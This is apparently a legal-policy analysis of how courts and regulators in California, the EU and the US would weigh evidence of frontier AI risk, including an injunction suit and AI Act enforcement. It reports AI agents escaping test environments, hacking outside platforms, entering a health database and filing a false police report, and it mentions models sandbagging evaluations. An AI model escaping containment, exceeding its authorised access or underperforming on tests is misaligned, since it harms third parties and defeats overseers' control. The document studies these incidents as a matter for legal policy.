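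Much of the evidence is about incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with hundreds of OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform. It also cites an agent that got into an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to Philadelphia police. Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026) notes that OpenAI has acknowledged the July incident and that METR was among its outside investigators. The incidents vary a lot in seriousness. In one of the less serious ones, an agent bypassed a paywall to see Georgia's vote counts.

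The other main source is the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share prospectus that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. These statements differ in value. In February 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but he co-founded OpenAI months later, so he was not speaking for the company. Anthropic was speaking for itself in its prospectus, but companies list everything that could go wrong in such documents, so a listed risk isn't necessarily likely.

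Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). No defendant had filed a response by the next day. OpenAI had already answered a similar request from Florida, which asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. It said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that rules should cover the whole industry.

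### What the nonprofits would have to prove

Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if the practice cost them money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In a doctors' association's 2023 case against an insurer, the California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss, as long as the resources were not spent on the lawsuit itself.

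If the case goes to trial, a judge will decide it without a jury, and the nonprofits must show that the facts they rely on are more likely true than not. They do not necessarily have to prove that a catastrophe is more likely than not. A judge could find a 25% chance of disaster proven and conclude that no company may impose such a risk. But California courts have been reluctant to act on threatened harm. In *Beck Development v. Southern Pacific* (1996), a dispute over contaminated land, an appeals court reasoned that fear of a doubtful or uncertain future injury does not justify an injunction against a nuisance. An agency has an easier task when it applies a statute about danger, as the EPA did with leaded petrol.

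For a permanent injunction, the nonprofits would also have to show that the unlawful conduct is likely to continue or recur. If they asked for a preliminary injunction before trial, the judge would weigh their chance of winning and the harm to each side in the meantime. A delay could cost the companies billions of dollars and would hold back useful products, but the nonprofits would argue that a catastrophe cannot be undone.

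The order the nonprofits want doesn't fit their best evidence very well. The July incident supports tighter control of agents in testing, but it gives much weaker support for a ban on every stronger model, including one with better safeguards. Hetzscholdt also objects that they treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it, although people safely use drugs and aircraft that nobody can predict perfectly. California judges may also refuse an injunction under this law if it would draw them into complex economic policy that legislators or regulators should handle.

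The judge would need a capability test to enforce the first order. A new model might be better than its predecessor at programming and worse at biology, and a company's score can depend heavily on the tools it uses. Unless the order specified the tests and the margin of error, the companies could not be sure what they were allowed to build.

### Expert testimony in California

Someone can testify about what happened in July from logs and records. Only an expert can explain what a benchmark score means or predict what a future model will do, and the judge can exclude an expert whose methods are too weak. Several defendants are based in California, so they probably cannot move the case to federal court just because the parties come from different states. If the case stays in state court, California's rules of evidence would apply.

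The main California ruling on speculative expert testimony is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small dental implant company claimed that a botched clinical trial had cost it between $220 million and $1.2 billion in profits. Its expert reached those figures by comparing the company with the largest in the industry. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony as speculative. An expert who predicted the end of civilisation from an AI model's high cyber score would risk the same result, because the score alone does not show how one would lead to the other.

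California has an additional rule for new scientific techniques, from *People v. Kelly* (1976), a voice identification case. The party relying on the technique must show that scientists in the field generally accept it, that the witness is qualified and that the evaluators followed the correct procedures. The rule is mainly meant to keep jurors from being overawed by evidence that looks technical, so it may matter less when a judge decides the case. If it applied, it would bind both sides. A company would struggle to show that scientists generally accept a model's failure on tests for dangerous capabilities as proof that the model is safe.

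Federal judges use a different test, set by the Supreme Court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. The Court made general acceptance one of several factors that judges can weigh flexibly. California's Supreme Court declined to adopt *Daubert* in 1994, but *Sargon* similarly requires the state's judges to check an expert's reasoning. The table applies the federal factors to a direct test of capability and to the kind of prediction the nonprofits need.

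| *Daubert* factor | Kimi K3's result on the cyber range | A forecast that stronger models will cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Can others test the method? | Yes, with the range and the same model version | Only partly. Researchers can check forecasts of scores, but not of an unprecedented disaster |
| Peer review and publication | Two governments published it, but outsiders cannot rerun every part of the wider assessment | Researchers publish such forecasts, but reviewers can check only the reasoning |
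| Known error rate and set procedures | Evaluators can calculate the margin from ten attempts, but not how often success on the range carries over to real companies | Unknown |
| General acceptance | Wide for measuring skill on a range, much less for predicting real attacks | Experts disagree sharply |

The result on the range would probably be admissible in either system if the expert claimed only that the model could attack a small, undefended network. The error rate would become a serious problem if the expert made a broader claim. To estimate it, researchers would have to compare test results with what models do outside the laboratory. Real incidents could help, but evaluators would need to count the models that scored well and did no harm as well as those that attacked someone.

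A victim who sued for damages after an attack would have a different difficulty, proving that AI was responsible. The families in *Daubert* lost when the case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, partly because their experts could not show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. Hong and colleagues' best estimate was that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. Under the formula from the secondhand smoke dispute, the chance that AI was responsible for a particular success would be 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%. Chat logs showing what the attacker asked and what the model answered would be much better evidence.

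Ramakrishnan proposes in a law review article that if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, courts could let a jury consider whether its developer was negligent without requiring further evidence of carelessness. That would help victims of an incident like the one in July, but not someone trying to prevent a disaster.

### Attacking a test the company published

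A company's own statements are generally admissible against it, even if they would not qualify as expert testimony. The nonprofits could therefore use Anthropic's system card against Anthropic, but they would need another route to use it against Google. If the suit survives the companies' early motions to dismiss, the nonprofits could also demand unpublished test results and internal messages, much as lawsuits brought out the tobacco companies' files.

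A developer that called its own published test unreliable would face questions about any earlier reliance on it, such as using it to decide that the model was safe to release or citing the score to customers or investors. If the developer had known about a serious flaw when it published the result, California could ask whether the report was misleading under SB 53. The developer would also struggle to reject an alarming score while relying on a reassuring one from the same test.

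But a developer can defend a test and still dispute what an opponent infers from it. As a precaution, Anthropic treated earlier models as CB-1, its label for significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. Doing so was not an admission that the models could give such help, and a judge who treated every precaution as an admission would punish careful developers. A developer making this argument would be most convincing if it had stated the test's limits when it published the result, because limits first mentioned after a lawsuit would look like an excuse.

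Developers might respond to such lawsuits by testing less or describing the results more vaguely. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can create bad incentives that no change to the liability rules would fully fix. SB 53 limits this response by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, even if those summaries could help someone sue them. If xAI won a broad ruling and the courts then struck down those duties, developers could withhold damaging results much more freely.

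## The European Union: titanium dioxide and the AI Act

Regulators in the European Union can test an AI model, take it off the market and fine its developer, who can challenge them in the EU courts. Those courts do not appear to have ruled yet on evidence about an AI model's capabilities. The most useful precedent is a dispute over titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paint, paper, cosmetics and toys. Manufacturers got the pigment's cancer classification overturned because officials had assessed one study badly.

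### The titanium dioxide study

In 2016 a French health and safety agency proposed that the EU classify titanium dioxide powder as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. The Risk Assessment Committee, an expert group at the European Chemicals Agency, preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen, and only for powder in which at least 1% of the particles were 10 micrometres across or smaller. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted the committee's version. In 2020 manufacturers, importers and users of the powder sued.

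The committee had relied mainly on one experiment, the Heinrich study, in which rats that inhaled titanium dioxide developed lung tumours. Scavenger cells normally clear dust from the lungs. If a rat inhales too much of almost any poorly soluble dust, the cells can't keep up, the lungs become inflamed and tumours can follow. Tumours at such a dose reveal little about the particular dust, so the committee had to check that the rats' lungs had not been excessively overloaded. It calculated how much space the dust took up:

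volume = mass / density

The committee used the density of individual titanium dioxide particles and concluded that the overload was acceptable. But very small particles clump together, and the gaps inside a clump make it less dense than the particles themselves. If the clumps were half as dense, the same mass of dust would fill twice the volume. The committee may therefore have underestimated the overload and relied on a study it should have rejected.

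In November 2022 the General Court, which hears most challenges to EU decisions first, annulled the classification. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), gives two reasons. First, the Commission made a manifest error in judging the study reliable. Second, it could classify only a substance with "the intrinsic property to cause cancer", and in the judges' view the tumours came from the quantity of dust in the lungs, not from titanium dioxide itself.

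France and the Commission appealed. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed their appeals on 1 August 2025. The trade magazine European Coatings reported that this removed the duty to label the powder. The court did not decide whether the cancer risk was an intrinsic property. In an independent opinion for the court, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta thought the General Court had read "intrinsic property" too narrowly, because a substance's physical form can be part of the hazard.

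In the first ruling, the judges found that officials had not justified the classification, which left the Commission free to try again with a better calculation. The manufacturers' association, TDMA (2022), overstated this when it announced that the court had found titanium dioxide was "not a category 2 carcinogen by inhalation". The announcement was also premature, because an annulled EU regulation stays in force until any appeal fails. By contrast, a decision addressed to a single AI developer would normally lose its effect as soon as the General Court annulled it.

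### Manifest error of assessment

EU judges may not replace officials' view of a complex scientific question with their own. They can intervene if officials misused their powers, clearly exceeded their discretion or made a manifest error of assessment, meaning an error serious enough to make the conclusion implausible. Officials must also show that they considered all the relevant factors. The test is similar to arbitrary-and-capricious review in the United States.

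The Court of Justice agreed with France and the Commission that the General Court had gone too far into the science by deciding that the committee's density figure was inappropriate, which only the committee could decide. But the Court of Justice upheld the annulment because the committee had ignored a relevant factor by never examining whether clumping affected its calculation. Ćapeta also thought the General Court had overstepped, but she would have set its ruling aside.

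The distinction is thin, since judges who fault a committee for ignoring clumping have already decided that clumping matters. In this case the judges needed little toxicology to decide that, because scientists knew that the particles clump and the committee itself had treated overload as a reason to trust or reject the study. The approach would be harder to defend if scientists disagreed about whether the missing factor was relevant.

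The Court of Justice also accepted that one study can be decisive even when the law requires officials to weigh all the evidence. This gives regulators more latitude than the US ruling on formaldehyde foam, in which the judges objected to reliance on a single experiment. But a regulator that builds its case on one study, or one AI benchmark, must examine the known weaknesses of that study or benchmark.

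### Precaution in the Pfizer case

The precautionary principle lets EU officials act against a possible serious harm before scientists have settled whether it is real. Its limits come largely from *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers mixed Pfizer's antibiotic virginiamycin into feed so that animals would grow faster. In 1998 the Council, which represents national governments, banned this use out of concern that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make related medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had seen no immediate danger to public health.

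The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to UNEP, the UN's environment agency. *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (Times Higher Education, 2002) covers this judgment and another issued the same day against Alpharma, also an antibiotic maker.

The case commentary *Precautionary principle* quotes the main passages of the Pfizer judgment. Officials do not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", but they may not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on scientifically unverified conjecture. They must first assess how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. The Council could depart from its scientific advisers' opinion, as long as its reasons were of comparable scientific quality.

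Pfizer and the titanium dioxide ruling are compatible. Pfizer lost because the Council had some scientific support for its concern and had weighed the gaps in the evidence. The Commission lost over titanium dioxide because its experts had left a factor out of the calculation behind their main study. An EU court can therefore accept incomplete evidence that officials have assessed carefully, and even a striking result can fail without that assessment.

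Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts on a simulated company network would probably count as incomplete evidence of a real risk. A prediction that the developer's next model will defeat well-defended networks would be much closer to conjecture if no test supported it. It is also unclear how far the precautionary principle applies to AI. The EU treaties mention it only for the environment, but the courts have extended it to areas such as public health. A model that could help someone make a pathogen fits that case law better than one that could hack a bank.

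### How the AI Act classifies a model

The AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. In deciding, it must consider criteria listed in an annex, including the model's benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users.

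Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this. In 2024 the General Court rejected an argument by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, under similar wording in the EU's law on large digital platforms.

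For AI, the burden is heavy because a model's failure on a test does not show that it lacks a capability. The exception is most likely to help a developer that used a lot of computing power to train a narrow or disappointing model.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send a "qualified alert" about a model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel needs only a reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for classification, but it must state its reasons and the facts behind them. An alert can lead to a designation or an evaluation but does not restrict a model by itself.

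A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. New safeguards might qualify, but a mistake in the original test might not, because it already existed when the Commission decided. The developer would then have to go to court, normally within two months. Article 52 gives this right only for designated models, not for those the Act classifies because of their training.

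The question that the Court of Justice left open about titanium dioxide could also arise under the AI Act. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to a model's capabilities, so if a model succeeded only with elaborate hacking software, its developer could argue that the danger came from the software. The Commission would have a good answer, because the annex requires it to consider a model's tools.

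### Evaluations, restrictions and fines

*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer is following the Act if its documents are not enough to tell. The Commission can then request changes under *Article 93* and fine a developer that refuses. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds detailed procedures.

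| Power | What the Commission needs | How the developer can respond first |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a model | Gaps in the developer's documents, or a systemic risk to investigate | It can object that an outside expert is not independent |
| Require safeguards | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | It normally gets at least 10 working days to comment |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A "necessary and appropriate" measure | The same |
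| Take urgent interim measures | A risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the Act | The procedures guarantee no hearing |
| Impose a fine | An intentional or negligent breach | It gets at least 21 days and up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence |

"Serious and substantiated concern" is close to the standard in *Pfizer*, as both require more than conjecture but less than proof. Oddly, Article 93 sets this standard for safeguards but not for the more drastic step of removing a model from the market. EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, so judges would probably still expect strong evidence for a removal.

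A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators had not granted, because the Act does not mention interim measures for general-purpose models. The Commission might reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. A high score on a dangerous-capability test does not itself break the Act, so to take interim measures the Commission would need initial evidence of a breach, such as a failure to assess or reduce the risk.

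The Commission's evaluators can ask for as much access to a model as the developer's own staff have, including to the weights. This removes a common weakness of outside tests, but the Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs of what the evaluators do, leaving it with no record of its own to check for mistakes such as a badly configured tool. The Commission must also consider whether an outside expert had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. That could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, who often work with developers.

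A developer facing a fine can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. The Commission must give it every document the findings mention, with confidential material redacted. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file, but its employees can't. The developer also has no right to internal documents from the Commission or the scientific panel, so it might never learn that some panel members had doubted a test. It would still know far more than an American developer whose model the NSA had tested in secret.

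**Court review.** The EU courts can review every Commission decision under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, a law firm's copy of the Act's introductory text. They have the most freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase because the European Commission's *Article 101* gives them "unlimited jurisdiction". For a recall, they would apply the manifest error test to the science and could only uphold or annul the decision. A developer could therefore get a closer review of a modest fine than of an order that cost it far more in sales.

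### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The detailed procedures have applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

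So far, the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was questioning OpenAI about the July incident, in which its agents had hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that had broken into three organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called these inquiries the first test of the Act's enforcement. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered the documents inadequate.

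*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a model off the market or fined a developer under these powers, so the courts have had nothing to review.

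Lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission can cite another provision, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess the risks of developing them. Its argument would be strongest if the models involved were already on the market. The dispute is about how the companies ran their tests, so server logs would matter more than benchmark scores.

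### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluations

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its safety chapter covers biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign it agree to meet several standards when they evaluate a model:

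- The test must measure what it is supposed to measure, its results must be relevant to conditions outside the test, and others must be able to reproduce them.
- Elicitation must at least match the tools and skill of the attackers the developer is worried about, and must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.
- Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable.
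- The developer's report to the AI Office must include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests.

Meeting these standards would make a finding easier to defend. The samples would let officials catch a faulty grader, and a developer that had matched real attackers' tools could not easily dismiss a high score as unrealistic. A low score would also be more convincing. But following the Code would not make up for having too few participants in a trial.

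The Code binds the developers that sign it, not the Commission's own evaluators. But a judge could reasonably ask why those evaluators had ignored a factor that the Commission expects developers to check. For example, if the evaluators never considered whether a model was underperforming on purpose, their mistake would resemble the one about clumping in the titanium dioxide case.

Signing the Code gives a developer limited legal protection. The Commission must take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, but only formal EU technical standards create a legal presumption that a developer has complied with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the same duties.

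The Commission may also struggle to check what developers report. Uuk describes an open letter which warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and called for the EU to verify their evaluation results. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

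## How a developer could contest a finding

Suppose Congress passes a law that lets an agency restrict AI models that pose an unreasonable risk of serious cyberattacks. After taking public comments, the agency publishes a threshold: it will restrict any model that completes more than 5% of attacks on its simulated company network. It gives a new model 20 attempts with the safeguards switched off, and the model completes the attack in 3 of them, or 15%. That same day, the agency bars the developer from selling the model. It tells the developer the score but does not hand over the logs, and the developer sues under the Administrative Procedure Act.

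### Legal authority

A developer's strongest objection to a restriction today would be that no law allows it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, found no US agency with specific authority over what AI models can do. Judges also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. If an agency lost on this ground, running more tests would not give it the authority it lacked.

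In this example, the agency has a good reply, because Congress passed the law for exactly this purpose. Mark and Scher think such a law would not have to list every measure, as long as it clearly covered them. The objection would therefore probably fail, unless the agency went beyond what the law covered. For instance, the agency might lose if the law covered only sales and the agency also barred the developer's own staff from using the model.

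### No chance to see or answer the evidence

If the statute is clear, the developer's best objection would be that it was not allowed to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, and this objection would probably succeed. Hesai won the right to do so against the Pentagon in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026). The D.C. Circuit explained that the right applied even though the statute did not mention it, because it comes from the Constitution. A developer facing a sales ban would probably have at least the same right.

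The agency's best defense for skipping notice is that it had to act quickly. Garcia accepted that this can be a good reason, and cited a 1974 case in which officials seized a yacht without warning because the owner could have sailed it away. An open-weight model a day from release is similar. Skipping notice is harder to justify for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off at any time.

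The agency might also argue that a reply from the developer would have changed nothing. The Pentagon argued this against Hesai, which had not said what evidence it would have offered, but the court refused to assume it. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology that the company could easily have corrected. An AI agency could make a similar mistake by misreading a log or testing the wrong version of a model.

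### No shown link to harm

The law in this example is about risk, and a test score measures only part of a risk. The number of successful attacks in a year is roughly:

successful attacks = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × success rate on real networks

If attackers make 1,000 attempts, the safeguards stop 90% of them and the model succeeds in 15% of the rest, 15 attacks will succeed. The agency measured only the model's success rate, and only on its own range. If nobody knows whether the safeguards stop 50% of attempts or 99%, the expected number of successful attacks could be anywhere from 1.5 to 75.

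The agency could reply that it explained the threshold when it adopted the rule, and that judges defer to expert predictions. That reply would probably succeed if the agency had made even rough estimates of the other two numbers. If it had only the score, the developer would probably win, as the foam industry did when the CPSC could not show how likely injuries were. Congress could remove most of this objection by defining the legal standard in terms of capability instead of risk.

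### Unrealistic conditions

A cyber range without defenders or alarms is easier to attack than many real networks. Mark and Scher expect judges to assess AI evaluation criteria under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Under that ruling, a decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or gave an implausible explanation.

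The agency's best reply is that many small companies have nobody watching their networks, and attackers look for weak targets. A court would probably accept that explanation if the agency had given it when it made the finding. If the agency had never considered the absence of defenders, or had claimed that the model threatened companies in general, the developer would have a good chance of winning.

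### No comparison with available models

The developer could argue, as Anthropic did over Fable 5, that other models can do the same thing. The agency could reply that it should restrict them all, but that reply works only if the agency is testing the other models too. Agencies must apply their criteria consistently, so the developer would probably win if it could show that the agency had left higher-scoring models on sale.

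Without such proof, the objection would probably not succeed on its own. It could still strengthen the argument about harm, because a judge deciding whether a risk is unreasonable may want to know what the restriction would achieve.

### Too few trials

Three successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 3%. If the true rate were 5%, the threshold, the model would still complete three or more attacks in about 7.5% of 20-attempt tests, so the result narrowly misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The agency could reply that arbitrary-and-capricious review has no such cut-off, and that its best estimate of 15% is three times the threshold.

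*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests asking whether the same decision is justified under every credible reading of the evidence. The restriction here is not, because at 3% the model would be under the threshold. But a court would probably not overturn it for that reason alone, unless the rule required a particular level of confidence.

The developer would have a stronger case if it asked for more attempts and the agency refused without a good reason. More attempts could also help the agency. If the model succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts, its success rate would still be 15%, but a model with a true rate of 5% would succeed at least 9 times in only about 3 of every 1,000 such tests.

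### An unvalidated test

The weakest objection is that nobody has validated the range as a predictor of real attacks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) lends this some support by arguing that rules based on benchmarks are unreliable if models have already seen the questions or the designers chose tasks strategically. But the agency could reply that no validated test exists, and that the EPA did not have to ignore the atrazine studies when it lacked a validated test, so a general demand for validation would probably fail.

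A more specific complaint could succeed. For example, if the developer found a published solution to the range in the model's training data, the agency would have to explain why the score did not simply reflect memorization.

### How the case would probably end

The developer would probably win on its right to reply, and perhaps on the link to harm. The judge would then normally send the decision back, and might leave the restriction in place in the meantime, as the D.C. Circuit did with Hesai's listing.

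Suppose the logs show that the grader wrongly counted one of the three successes. The agency fixes the grader and runs 60 new attempts, and the model completes nine. The agency also builds a second range with active defenders, where the model fails all 60 attempts, which rules out a success rate above about 5%. The agency now has good evidence that the model endangers undefended networks, but little evidence that it endangers defended ones. It could defend a narrower restriction, such as letting the developer sell the model only to customers whose identity it has checked.

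The developer would have spent months in court to have a ban replaced with a condition. It might have got the same result sooner by offering its own logs and asking for a second test.

### How much evidence should officials need?

A judge would decide only whether the agency met the standard in the law. Researchers disagree about how high that standard should be. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation makes the evidence harder to get, because companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.

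Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no record of unprecedented ones. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Companies also fund or employ many of the researchers. Casper and colleagues point to a 2024 article by 17 academics, which argued that evidence of the risks behind "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard. Five of the 17 had industry affiliations that the article did not list.

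Casper and colleagues do accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing rules on what developers may do with their models. But they see it as a reason to hurry with rules that produce information, such as duties to register models, report incidents and commission outside risk assessments. By that standard, a developer facing a sales ban can fairly demand good evidence. California has acted similarly. Governor Newsom called for empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024, and a year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

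Others worry that officials will use weak evidence to justify excessive controls. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047 because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from human-level AI. The evidence that models can carry out cyberattacks is far stronger now than when these objections were made in 2024, but forecasts of unprecedented disasters still lack past data for calibration.

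Commercial interests can distort the evidence in both directions. Casper and colleagues concentrate on companies that play down risks, but a developer can also gain from an alarming result. Such a result advertises the model's capabilities and can support licensing rules that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. An agency should therefore check a developer's alarming results as carefully as its reassuring ones.

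In response to the worry about overreach, Casper and colleagues argue that reporting duties would lead to stricter rules only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. This argument is reasonable when the evidence is public, but less reassuring when officials can act without publishing any, as they did against Fable 5.

### Telling sound criticism from manufactured doubt

A critic's motives are a poor guide to whether its criticisms are right. Philip Morris wanted to discredit the EPA's report on secondhand smoke, yet some of the tobacco industry's criticisms were sound. A critic's behavior is easier to check, so the table applies five tests of behavior to the developer in the example.

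| Question | Suggests sound criticism | Suggests manufactured doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Does it share its data? | It gives the agency the logs of all its own runs | It releases only the runs in which the model failed |
| Has it named evidence that would change its mind? | It agrees before the retest that seven successes in 60 would settle the question | It finds a new objection after every retest |
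| Does it apply the same standard to safety claims? | It accepts that 20 failed attacks would not prove a model safe | It once cited 20 failed attacks as proof of safety, but now calls 20 attempts too few |
| Does it suggest a better test? | It asks for a range with defenders and offers to help build one | It insists that no test can predict real attacks |
| Does it disclose who paid? | It names the outside experts it hired | Its experts appear independent until someone finds the contracts |

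The chromium industry failed the first test with its four-plant study. Philip Morris's proposed cut-off for relative risks failed the second test because more studies could not have met the cut-off.

Failing one test proves little, because a developer may have good reason to withhold working exploits or customers' data, although it could show them to a vetted reviewer. Even a critic that fails all five tests can be right about a particular error, and the agency should correct that error. The tests are more useful for deciding how long to wait for the critic's next objection. They also apply to the agency, which deserves less trust if it hides its logs or will not say what result would clear the model.

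### Declaring assumptions in advance

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review them. A developer that calls an existing model safe has to assume that evaluators considered every relevant way to cause harm, that their substitute tasks measured the real ones well, and that they brought out the model's full abilities.

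An agency that wants to restrict a model has to assume that a model that passes the test could also succeed in a real attack. If the agency in the example had written down and justified this assumption before testing, it would have had to address the lack of defenders in its test before anyone sued.

Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for models that might cause harm by acting on their own. They propose halting development in those cases. If applied strictly, this rule could stop work on the most advanced models even if no test found a problem. A regulator could instead require the declarations without the automatic halt, which would take only some paperwork and expert time.

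### Deeper access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators often get only a few days with a model and can do little more than send it prompts. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. At the middle, they also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information about it. At the highest, they can examine everything and retrain the model.

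Giving evaluators better access and more time reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers, so a developer that disputes a score has reason to want both. But evaluators could leak trade secrets or weaknesses in the filters, or carry know-how from one company to another. Longer tests also take up developers' staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think secure interfaces and confidentiality agreements could limit most of these problems, though setting them up also takes staff time.

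*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden, a balance that EU law requires. Evaluators may need only basic access to test a minor update, whereas a test that could lead to a model being taken off the market justifies much more access.

### Independent assessors for classified tests

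The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

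The extra step would take time and money, which the Federation considers manageable. A more serious limitation is that the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, sponsors the centres the Federation names. The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government, though they could still catch ordinary testing errors.

### Exemptions from ordinary procedure

US rulemaking is slow compared with AI development. According to Mark and Scher, White House review can take up to 90 days before an agency proposes a rule and another 90 before it issues the final version. Public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days in between. If the agency needs to collect information from ten or more companies, it may also need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that this approval can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268 if none overlap.

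Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", but judges interpret this exception narrowly. They accepted it for a security rule on pilots' licences after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A judge later blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because the health agency had misused the exception. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI licensing from all three procedures.

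This would save many months but remove the stage when outsiders can easily point out mistakes. In the example, someone would probably have asked about the missing defenders during public comment. Without that stage, the agency might first hear the question from a judge and have nothing in its records to answer it with.

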